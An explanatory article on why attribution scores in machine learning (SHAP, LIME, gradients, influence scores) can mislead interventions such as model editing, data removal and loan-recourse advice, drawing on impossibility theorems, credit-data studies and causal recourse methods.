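# When attribution-based feedback misleads corrective action on AI systems

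## Attributions, interventions and why one need not predict the other

In machine learning, an attribution assigns credit or blame for a model's output, usually as an attribution score, a number for how much one input, internal part or training example contributed. Researchers use these scores to understand models and also to correct them. They find what a bad output seems to depend on, change it, and expect the output to improve. In doing so, they are predicting the effect of an intervention. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, the training data, a weight (a number set by training) or an activation (a number the network computes while processing an input). A score can divide the credit correctly and still be a poor predictor of what an intervention will do.

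In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trace the three targets of blame to three research communities. Explainable AI scores inputs, such as the words of a document or the variables in a loan application, and the matching action is to change the input. If the change gets a person approved after an algorithm refused them, it is called recourse. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside networks and scores internal parts, from single neurons to whole layers. Its matching actions are steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the activations while the model runs, and editing, which permanently changes the weights. Data-centric AI scores training examples, and the matching action is to remove the suspect ones and retrain the model.

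### How the scores come about

All three communities use the same few techniques, as Zhang and colleagues show. Of these, the gradient takes the least compute. It is the rate at which the output changes when one quantity changes slightly while everything else stays fixed. Multiplying the gradient by the size of a proposed change gives a first-order estimate of that change's effect. The estimate is good for small changes but can be far off for large ones, because the rate itself may change.

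Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a team's winnings. Let the players join one at a time, record how much the winnings rise as each one joins, and average each player's contribution over every possible order of joining. Written out for player i in a game of n players, where v(S) is what a group S can earn without i, the value is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

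*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method built on this idea, which treats inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the output over values the input might have had. Simpler versions substitute a fixed baseline value. Either way, the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

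LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates a model near one input with a simpler model, called a local surrogate. It makes altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words at random, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear formula with only a few terms to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the input. The formula's coefficients are the attribution scores, and they describe the model near that one input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a word that matters there may not matter elsewhere.

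It is also not obvious what a model's internal parts are. One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many match a recognisable concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that different sets of directions can rebuild the activations about equally well, so the features a researcher finds are not the only possible ones.

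A researcher can score an SAE feature from the gradient or from how its activity varies with the output (an observational score). The more direct test is ablation, in which the researcher sets a component to zero or to its average and sees what changes. In causal tracing, the researcher instead corrupts a prompt and restores activations one place at a time until the answer returns. For training examples, the usual measure is the influence score, which estimates how behaviour would change if one example carried slightly more weight.

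### Contribution, change and repair

People use attribution scores to judge what contributed to an output, what would change that output, and what would repair the system's behaviour in general. These are different questions, and an answer to one is at best a hint about the others.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the gaps with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. The activations at some layer may predict refusal, but something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can use them to control refusal, at least on the prompts tested. A researcher may even find the change that would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that slipped past its safeguards. None of this establishes that the same change will work against a new kind of attack, as a repair must. When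 Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half were worded in a way that could imply a stronger causal claim than the method supported. They attributed this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

In an early experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, attributions led to a successful repair. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was accurate on 94.0% of held-out posts, but LIME gave high scores to words like "Posting", header text that appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism class. On separately collected web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning then looked at LIME's explanations and marked words to delete. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier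 without those words, showed the new explanations to new workers, and repeated this for three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and each finished classifier took about eleven minutes of human time.

The workers deleted only the top-scoring words that seemed to them unrelated to religion, so their knowledge of the subject supplied what the scores lacked. The experiment then measured success by retraining the model and testing it on fresh data. This mattered because a comparison classifier, trained on data with many of the misleading words already removed, reached 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the newsgroup posts. Anyone who checked the repair only on the original data would have concluded that it had made the model worse.

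### A worked example: max(x1, x2)

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs, max(x1, x2). Both inputs are 1, and an absent input is replaced by a baseline value of 0. The output is 1 if at least one input is present and 0 otherwise.

The inputs can be added in two orders. If x1 is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets a credit of 1. If it is added second, the output is already 1 and it gets a credit of 0. The average is 0.5, and by symmetry x2 also gets 0.5. The two scores add up to the whole output, as they should. But setting x1 to 0 leaves the output at max(0, 1), which is still 1, and setting x2 to 0 instead gives the same result. Removing either input alone therefore has no effect on the output, even though each has a score of 0.5.

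The arithmetic is correct, but it is a mistake to read an average as a forecast. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, observe that the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions that go into its Shapley value. In the example, the planned change depends on what x1 contributes when x2 is already present, which is 0. The rest of x1's score comes from the case where x2 is absent, which is not the actual situation. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) applies the same calculation to two AI models that give identical responses. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, although either one could be removed without loss.

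Other methods give different results on this example but have the same problem. A linear surrogate fitted with equal weight to the four combinations of present and absent inputs has a slope of 0.5 for each input, so it predicts that removing either one will lower the output by 0.5, when the true fall is 0. The gradient has no single value at this point, since raising x1 raises the output by the same amount while lowering x1 has no effect. Ablating the inputs one at a time gives scores of 0 and 0. These correctly predict the effect of removing either input alone, but someone who concluded that neither input mattered and removed both would see the output drop to 0. The effect of removing x1 depends on x2, and separate scores for the two inputs cannot represent that dependence.

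Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide credit, though. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned one dollar for each correct answer of the best scorer. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, and participants' own divisions of the $5 agreed with SHAP much better than with two rival methods. But if the second man had stayed at home, the group would still have earned $5. Participants were judging what each man deserved, and they weren't asked what would happen if one of them left.

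A score can mislead even when no inputs are redundant. Kumar and colleagues give a model with a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 against an average of 0, so the input's score is +2. That output is the model's maximum, so moving x in either direction lowers it, even though a reader would naturally take the positive score to mean that a higher x is better.

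Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues generalized such examples in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their result covers every method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and when the model is a sum of separate terms, one per input, each input's score must depend only on its own term. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks are, then for any score an input might receive, there is one model in which raising that input raises the output and another in which raising it lowers the output. A user can't tell from the score which model they have, so in the worst case they predict the effect of raising the input no better than by guessing.

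Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on eight standard datasets, because a worst case over all conceivable networks may not describe the ones people train. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, though not on images. Attributions are reliable for linear models, however, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. Running the model on the changed input and checking the output avoids the problem.

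### Redundancy in networks and training data

Trained language models have the structure of the max example in many places. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report a clear case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads (parts that carry information from one word position to another) are mainly responsible for writing the name. The model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one on its internal scale. Ablating all three heads changes that difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

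Unlike x2, the backups do little until the main heads fail. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly idle backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part under any score that measures parts one by one in the intact model, whether it uses activations, gradients or single ablations. They also tested how well different scores pick out the eight known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best attribution score from the intact model reached 0.665, while a score comparing each head's ablation effect before and after removal of the main three reached 0.941.

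Redundancy often weakens an intervention without cancelling it. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation head by head in the model Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers showed it, but a small, noticeable change in output remained. Redundancy can also extend to whole circuits, the sets of parts that jointly carry out a task. The search procedure in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that did the same job when the inputs varied, so suppressing the one that a search returns may leave another in place.

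If two training documents teach a model the same fact, deleting either one and retraining may change nothing. A leave-one-out test, which compares the model trained with and without a single example, would then score both documents at zero, while a Shapley method would split the credit between them. A reader could not tell from either set of scores that removing the fact requires deleting both documents.

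### A different causal model for each action

Predicting the result of an intervention from an attribution score requires a sufficiently accurate causal model, which describes what else changes when one thing is changed. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a formal version, in which a causal model consists of a set of quantities, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each quantity that determines its value from the others. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a constant, and the quantities that depend on it are updated accordingly.

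Setting a quantity differs from observing it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a program that outputs x1 and ignores x2, run on data in which the two are always equal. An observer who sees that x2 is 1 can infer that the output is 1, but setting x2 to 1 does not change the output. When both inputs are 1, a Shapley method gives x2 a score of 0.25 if it fills in missing inputs by observation and 0 if it does so by intervention. Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional version and stress that it assumes only that a program's inputs cause its output, and nothing about how the things those inputs represent are related in the world.

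A lender's formula is not enough to predict how a loan decision will change if the applicant earns more. A higher income may mean a new job, which resets years in employment, another variable on the form, to zero. The prediction also requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances.

Steering needs a model of the forward computation, the steps from prompt to output. Researchers are unusually well placed to build one because, as Geiger and colleagues remark, a network's internal quantities can be measured and manipulated with perfect precision, unlike those of weather, brains or economies. Researchers can easily test a forecast about steering on a given prompt by running the steered model, but its behaviour on untried prompts remains uncertain.

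That uncertainty becomes the main problem with editing. A changed weight acts on every later prompt, so the editor needs to predict how the change will affect answers to rewordings of the same question, facts that follow from the edited one, and facts that should stay the same. Joshi and colleagues cite edits that reverted when the question was paraphrased. An edit can therefore succeed completely on the prompt that motivated it and still fail to repair the model.

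Removing data requires a causal model of the training process, which is the hardest of the four to check. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that retraining once for every example takes too much computation, so researchers use influence scores to estimate the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. Deleting the example is not a tiny change. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) defines influence only relative to a chosen behaviour, a chosen change to the example, and a chosen training process, such as full retraining or a brief update. Two rankings can therefore both be exact and still disagree, because they measure different influences. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) notes that two training runs on the same data can also yield different models, since the starting weights and the order of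 the examples are random. A deletion therefore changes a distribution of possible models, and some examples alter that distribution drastically without necessarily moving its average.

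## Loan applicants given top-ranked reasons that cannot change the decision

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application for credit to give the applicant the "principal reasons". These reasons can expose discrimination, help applicants find errors in their records and show them how to qualify next time. Official guidance recommends listing up to four. Lenders commonly choose them by scoring the model's variables with SHAP or LIME and listing those with the highest scores, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024). The duty remains in force, although the regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and Regulation B was revised in 2026, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin,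 Němeček and Biega, 2026).

An applicant may well read the letter as advice on what to change. Cheon and colleagues measured how often that advice could work.

### The responsiveness score

For each variable, they calculated the share of the changes a person could make to it that would turn the refusal into an approval. They call this the responsiveness score. If Rⱼ(x) is the set of points that a person with data x can reach by changing variable j, and f is the model, then

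μⱼ(x) = (number of points x′ in Rⱼ(x) where f(x′) = approve) / (number of points in Rⱼ(x)),

and the score is 0 if the person cannot change the variable at all. The reachable set depends on rules about what can change. Cheon and colleagues used only rules that they considered indisputable. For example, nobody can choose a different age, and a count of late payments has to be a whole number. If changing one variable necessarily changes another, the reachable point includes both changes.

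In the worked example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The applicant could pay off loans to leave two, one or none. The model approves the applicant with two loans or none but refuses with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor variable is to find a guarantor, which leads to approval, so that variable scores 1. Age scores 0. The calculation takes four runs of the model, one for each possible change.

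Cheon and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound because real people face more constraints than these rules capture. That is right for a score of 0, which extra constraints cannot raise, but a positive score can rise or fall. If the person in the example could afford to pay off only one loan, the only reachable point would be two loans, and the score would rise from 2/3 to 1.

### What the lists contained

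Cheon and colleagues used three public datasets. HELOC covers 5,842 applications for home equity credit with 43 variables, the German credit data covers 1,000 applicants with 36, and Give Me Some Credit covers 120,268 borrowers with 23. All the variables were discrete, so the team could list every reachable point and compute exact scores.

Cheon and colleagues trained three types of model on each dataset. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and XGBoost adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. For each applicant a model rejected, they checked whether changing any one of the four variables with the highest SHAP or LIME scores could lead to approval.

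The lists of top-ranked reasons usually contained no variable that could change the loan decision on its own. For logistic regression on HELOC, this was true of 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists. One applicant to an XGBoost model trained on Give Me Some Credit got a SHAP list of four variables, including age and credit utilization (the share of available credit in use). Each was either impossible to change or of no help. The list omitted two variables that would have helped, monthly income and having several lines of credit.

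Dropping the variables that nobody can change and listing the highest-ranked of the rest still left most lists on HELOC with nothing useful. The share of such lists fell from 77.3% to 70.3% for SHAP and from 92.7% to 76.8% for LIME. Even after this filtering, lists on which every variable worked were very rare, at 0.2% for SHAP.

### How much of the failure lies in the model

A list of single variables cannot help applicants who need to change two variables at once, and no list can help those the model will refuse whatever they do. The table separates these groups. All figures are percentages of the applicants each model refused.

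| Data and model | One change can be enough | Only several changes together | No recourse | SHAP list includes a variable that works | The same, after dropping unchangeable variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| HELOC, random forest | 31.7 | 37.0 | 31.3 | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 25.3 | 21.6 | 53.1 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| German, logistic regression | 74.2 | 18.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
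| German, random forest | 48.0 | 23.4 | 28.6 | 10.9 | 35.4 |
| German, XGBoost | 68.2 | 20.0 | 11.8 | 0.9 | 32.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 93.2 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 73.2 | 79.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 56.7 | 69.4 |

For logistic regression on HELOC, only 41.0% of refused applicants could have succeeded by changing a single variable. No ranking could have given the other 59.0% a useful list. They account for about three quarters of SHAP's 77.3% failure rate, and SHAP's ranking accounts for the remaining 18.3 percentage points. Among applicants who had a variable that worked, SHAP found one for 55%, or 72% after the filtering, while LIME found one for only 18%.

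The German data shows the reverse. A single change could have reversed the decision for 74.2% of the people whom logistic regression refused, but SHAP did not list a useful variable for any of them. Only 9 of the 36 variables could be changed, and the others kept them off SHAP's list. Most of the failure here comes from the ranking, although the group has only about 230 people.

The share of refused applicants with no recourse also depends on the model. The three HELOC models were about equally good at ranking applicants who would repay above those who would not, scoring between 0.785 and 0.790 on held-out data, where 0.5 is chance. But logistic regression left 22.2% of refused applicants with no recourse and XGBoost left 53.1%, a difference that a lender comparing the models only on accuracy would have no reason to notice.

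Cheon and colleagues give a small example of how an accurate model can leave some applicants with no way to get a loan. A lender has records on 160 people and knows only whether each is 60 or older and whether they have savings of at least 60,000. Younger people with savings are the only one of the four groups in which most people repaid, so the most accurate model approves them and refuses everyone else. An older person is refused no matter how much they save.

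SHAP would nevertheless attribute half of the rejection to savings. The model approves 40 of the 160 people, so its average output is 0.25, and its output for an older person without savings is 0. Fixing either age or savings at this person's value brings the output to 0, so the two variables share the difference equally, at −0.125 each. As in the max(x1, x2) example, the division is fair, but it wrongly suggests that gaining savings would raise the output.

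Some of these figures depend on debatable choices. In the German data, Cheon and colleagues treated the size and length of the loan as fixed, although an applicant could ask to borrow less. In their rank-by-rank plots, they ordered variables by the size of the score regardless of sign, so a variable that counted in an applicant's favour could rank high. If they built the lists of reasons the same way, a lender that listed only adverse variables might do somewhat better. Every variable on the lists they built from responsiveness scores could change the decision, but this was true by construction, so it is not independent evidence for the method.

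### Changes of the wrong size or in the wrong direction

Naming a variable that can change the decision may still be poor advice if the letter does not state how far, or in which direction, to move it. To study this, Cheon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on a version of Give Me Some Credit with continuous variables such as exact income. The model rejected 23,459 people. The researchers could no longer list every reachable point, so they sampled 500 for each variable a person could change.

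Credit utilization appeared on 32.3% of the SHAP lists, but changing it could lead to approval in only 10.7% of those cases. In 9%, it worked only at particular values. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at a utilization below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, so they would have been approved at 66% but rejected if they had cut it further to 55%.

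Monthly income appeared on 48.1% of the lists and could change the decision in 20.6% of those cases. In 10.7%, the applicant would have had to earn less. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approval only by earning at least 581 less. An applicant would be unlikely to guess this from a letter that gave income as a reason for refusal.

Cheon and colleagues then counted the variables that could change the decision, did so consistently past some threshold, and did so in the direction most people would expect. Fewer than 7% of the lists included any such variable, and no list consisted entirely of them. The problem again comes partly from the model. A lender could use a linear model, in which raising a variable always moves the output in the same direction, though a weight can still have an unexpected sign.

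### Accurate reasons that do not help

A more accurate attribution may not solve the ranking problem, because an accurate reason can still be useless to the applicant. Regulation B mainly requires accuracy. Its official interpretation requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered", but does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

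Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. It groups related variables into factors and uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant among those factors. Suppose a short credit history and high credit utilization add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally between credit history and utilization, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilization would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

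Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail where either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Both would score 0, as with max(x1, x2), and drop off the list. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice between rankings has to depend on the purpose of the notice, and do not propose a rule to replace the Shapley one.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) found the same problem in explanations written by language models. The decisions came from explicit rules for public benefits, student aid and computer access, so they involved no approximation. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that their assets were too high. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, the rules would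 still bar them because of the home.

When several reasons each justify a refusal, fixing one can reverse the decision only if all the reasons share a variable that can be changed. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar tested, at least 95% of refusals with two or more reasons could not be reversed by fixing just one. He also tested ways to tell helpful explanations from unhelpful ones across 20 language models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking whether an explanation gave a true reason scored 0.49, while asking a strong model, GPT-6 Luna, whether acting on the explanation would work scored 0.97.

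### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot reveal

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies directly to recourse, since an applicant needs to know whether to raise or lower a variable. They set the question up as a test. A user sees only the attribution score and must decide whether the model's output rises or falls with the variable near the applicant's current value. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of answering correctly for a model of one kind and for a model of the other, each in the worst case. The theorem is that

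sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin flip achieves exactly 1 because it is right half the time for each kind of model, and no way of reading the score can guarantee more.

The theorem assumes first that the variable can vary around the applicant's value and that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood. Second, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

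The proof is easiest to follow with a single variable. Suppose two lenders' models use only income. Both give a certain applicant an output of 0.3, and both average 0.5 over the baseline population. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and that average, so income, as the only variable, gets a score of −0.2 in both models. But one model's output may rise as income increases from the applicant's level while the other's falls, as long as the rest of each curve brings the average to 0.5. The applicant therefore can't tell from the score whether earning slightly more would raise the output, because the score also depends on how the model treats people with very different incomes. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the proof to many variables by considering models whose output depends on only one of them. Each variable's score must depend only on its own term in the model, so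 that variable gets the same score as in the one-variable case.

Attribution scores can mislead even when the model is simple. Besides testing trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues considered models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. They calculated that at x = 1, for a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

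The theorem does not apply to linear models. In a linear model, a variable's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so anyone who knows that difference can work out the weight and its direction. Logistic regression is linear apart from its final conversion to a probability, so the theorem cannot explain its 77.3% failure rate on HELOC. The direction of each effect was recoverable, but many of the variables could not change, or could not change enough to cross the threshold for approval.

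Correlated variables cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two correlated variables have equal effects, any model that ranks one above the other has an equally accurate counterpart that reverses the order. In its simulations of this case, the order flipped about half the time. An applicant's top reason could then depend on which of two equally good models the lender happened to train. Versions of SHAP that account for the correlation do not avoid this problem, although they can help when the two effects differ.

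### Why useful advice sometimes has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no attribution method, even one designed for recourse, can in general be both recourse sensitive and robust. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can reach a satisfactory outcome, it points in a direction that leads to one. It is robust if a small change in the person's data never changes the attribution abruptly. Robustness is desirable because similar people should get similar advice.

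The theorem states that for any reasonable measure of what the person wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. The assumptions are weak:

- The person can move only a limited distance δ, either freely, by changing at most a fixed number of variables, or in certain permitted directions.
- Their satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the change. It must be possible for some change in output to satisfy them, and they must not be satisfied already.
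- The space of possible data contains a straight line longer than δ along which they can move.

The model f(x) = x² shows why the two properties conflict. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by up to 2. Moving right by 2 raises the output by 4x + 4, which is enough if x is at least −0.75. By symmetry, moving left by 2 is enough if x is at most 0.75. Below −0.75 only a move to the left works, so the attribution must be negative. Above 0.75 only a move to the right works, so it must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point could reach the goal by moving either way, but a score of zero gives them no direction.

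SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, behaves this way. It gives a score of 2x for this model, which points in a useful direction everywhere except at x = 0. Fokkema and colleagues found a similar failure with an automatic check that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. Darkening either one could fix this. For one rejected photo, every method they tried assigned the same score to every pixel, and following those scores would not have changed the contrast.

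Counterfactual explanations describe the nearest input that would get a better decision. They always provide recourse if it is within reach, but a small change in the applicant's input can completely change the explanation. For example, if a model refuses everyone inside a circle and approves everyone outside it, the shortest way out reverses direction when an applicant near the centre moves to the opposite side of it.

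The theorem guarantees only that some problematic models exist. Fokkema and colleagues expect them to be common, because the conflict arises whenever some people need to move one way, others need to move the opposite way, and a group in between could do either. Linear models avoid it if the goal is simply approval, as does any continuous model whose approved region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two approved points never leaves the region. In these models the shortest route to approval is unique and changes gradually from one person to the next, but few models in practical use are so simple.

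A lender could instead offer a set of options, so that an applicant in the middle hears about both directions. It could also explain the decision using new variables in which the model is linear. Or it could give up robustness, which Fokkema and colleagues consider less important than recourse. Their result is less damaging than that of Bilodeau and colleagues for anyone who only wants advice that works, because a method designed for recourse can still provide it if the advice is allowed to change abruptly between similar applicants.

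### Querying the model directly

Neither theorem prevents a lender from changing an applicant's data, running the model again and looking at the decision, which is how the responsiveness score works. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used the same idea to certify that a person has no recourse. For discrete variables, its method lists every combination of values the person can reach and queries the model at each one. This works for any type of model because it needs only the decisions.

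When there are too many possible changes to list, a random sample gives a probabilistic answer. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tests statistically whether the share of successful changes is below a threshold such as 1%. If none of the changes succeed in a sample of 500, the size Cheon and colleagues used, we can be 99% confident that the true share is no more than about 1%. Recourse may still be possible, because a sample can miss a narrow range of values that would work.

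The number of queries grows quickly with the number of variables that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated it for models whose output cannot change faster than a known rate L. To detect whether moving one variable by up to δ can change the output by ε, n random queries succeed with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and they never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a movement of 5% and a change in output of 1%, five queries are enough for a 92% chance of detection. For ten variables at once, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. A lender can easily run that many queries on its own model, but an applicant usually cannot run any. The answers also describe only the model's response to the data entered, so they depend on a correct account of how changing one variable affects the others.

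Direct querying leaves open what to tell people for whom no single change works. For logistic regression on HELOC, only 41.0% of refused applicants would get a list based on responsiveness scores. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning applicants who need to change several things at once. For those with no recourse, they suggest withholding explanations and alerting developers or regulators. But US law requires reasons for every refusal, partly to expose discrimination. In the savings example, age has a responsiveness score of 0, so a list of responsive variables would leave out what blocks an older applicant. A notice that served both disclosure and recourse would give the actual grounds for the refusal and, separately, list any changes the lender had confirmed would work or say that none would.

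## Recourse advice with and without a causal model

A lender can query a model to find out which changes to an application would get it approved. But the applicant has to make those changes in real life, where changing one thing often changes others. The advice may therefore fail even if it names a variable that matters and gives the right amount to change it by, which many lists based on SHAP or LIME don't do.

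### Where to get to, and how

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue that people learn "where they need to get to, but not how to get there" from counterfactual explanations, which describe the nearest approved input. Earlier methods derived advice from the difference x* − x, where x is the applicant's data and x* is the nearest approved input. The applicant was advised to change each variable by the corresponding amount.

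That step assumes that changing the listed variables leaves all the others as they were, and that a change that looks small in the data is easy to make. Karimi and colleagues give the example of rice farmers whose model predicts a field's yield from its altitude, temperature and other variables. The nearest input with a better prediction might be the same field at a higher altitude, with its temperature unchanged. But if temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, no such field exists, and a real field higher up may yield no more than the old one.

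### Structural causal models and the do-operation

A structural causal model is a causal model written as equations. Each equation contains a variable's direct causes and a background term that stands for everything unmeasured. For a loan applicant, the equations might be

salary = U₁

balance = 0.3 × salary + U₂

Here U₂ is the amount by which this person's bank balance differs from 30% of their salary. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, in this case a single arrow from salary to balance. A variable's descendants are all the variables reachable from it by following the arrows.

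The do-operation is the notation for an intervention. Under do(salary = 85,000), the constant 85,000 replaces the equation for salary, and the balance rises because its equation still contains the salary. By contrast, do(balance = 30,000) does not change the salary, because a larger bank balance does not raise a person's pay. To predict what an action would do for a particular person, Karimi and colleagues first work out the background terms from that person's current data. They then replace the equations for the variables the person acts on and recompute the other variables with the same background terms.

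Some actions add to a variable while its usual causes continue to affect it. An applicant who borrows money from family would normally keep saving, so the predicted balance should include both the loan and the amount given by the savings equation.

Karimi and colleagues prove that following a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to bring a person to the intended point if and only if the variables the person changes have no descendants, meaning that no other variables causally depend on them. If there are descendants, their values will generally change too, and the person will end up at a different point, where the model may or may not approve them. The result does not imply that such advice usually fails.

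An applicant could restore the guarantee by holding every descendant at its old value. In the loan example, this would mean getting a raise and keeping all of it out of the bank, which would take extra effort and make approval less likely.

### Two loan calculations

In the main example given by Karimi and colleagues, the applicant has a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000. The lender approves anyone for whom

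salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225,000.

The applicant's total is 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. A counterfactual explanation could change only the salary, which would require a raise of 25,000, or only the balance, which would require another 5,000 in the bank.

Now suppose the savings equation holds. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the total directly and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 through savings, so a raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = 10,000 closes the gap. The applicant's background term is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500, so after the raise the balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000 and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is enough. The naive advice would also work, but following it means getting two and a half times the raise the applicant needs, and some people would give up when they heard that.

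The equation leaves out time. If the salary is annual, the extra 3,000 takes a year to accumulate. Someone who reapplied on the day of the raise would have a total of 210,000, and the lender would refuse them again.

The same advice can also fail completely. Suppose the applicant can get the raise of 25,000 only by taking a job in another city, and moving there costs 5,000 of their balance. If they reapply before saving any of the higher salary, their total is 100,000 + 5 × 20,000 = 200,000, the same as before, and they are refused again. The explanation was correct about the model, which would have approved a salary of 100,000 with a balance of 25,000, but taking the job also reduced the balance.

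If the applicant waited until 30% of the raise was in the bank, the balance would be 27,500 and the total 237,500, so the lender would approve them. Even then, a move that cost more than 7,500 would leave the total too low for approval. The lender's formula is the same in all these scenarios, so querying it could not distinguish between them.

Karimi and colleagues also compared naive and causal advice on part of the German credit data. One applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classed him as risky. The nearest counterfactual was the same man aged 38, so the naive advice was to wait six years. The causal method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. This took 42% less effort, measured by adding up the changes as fractions of each variable's range. For 50 refused applicants,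 the naive advice took on average 39% more effort than the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

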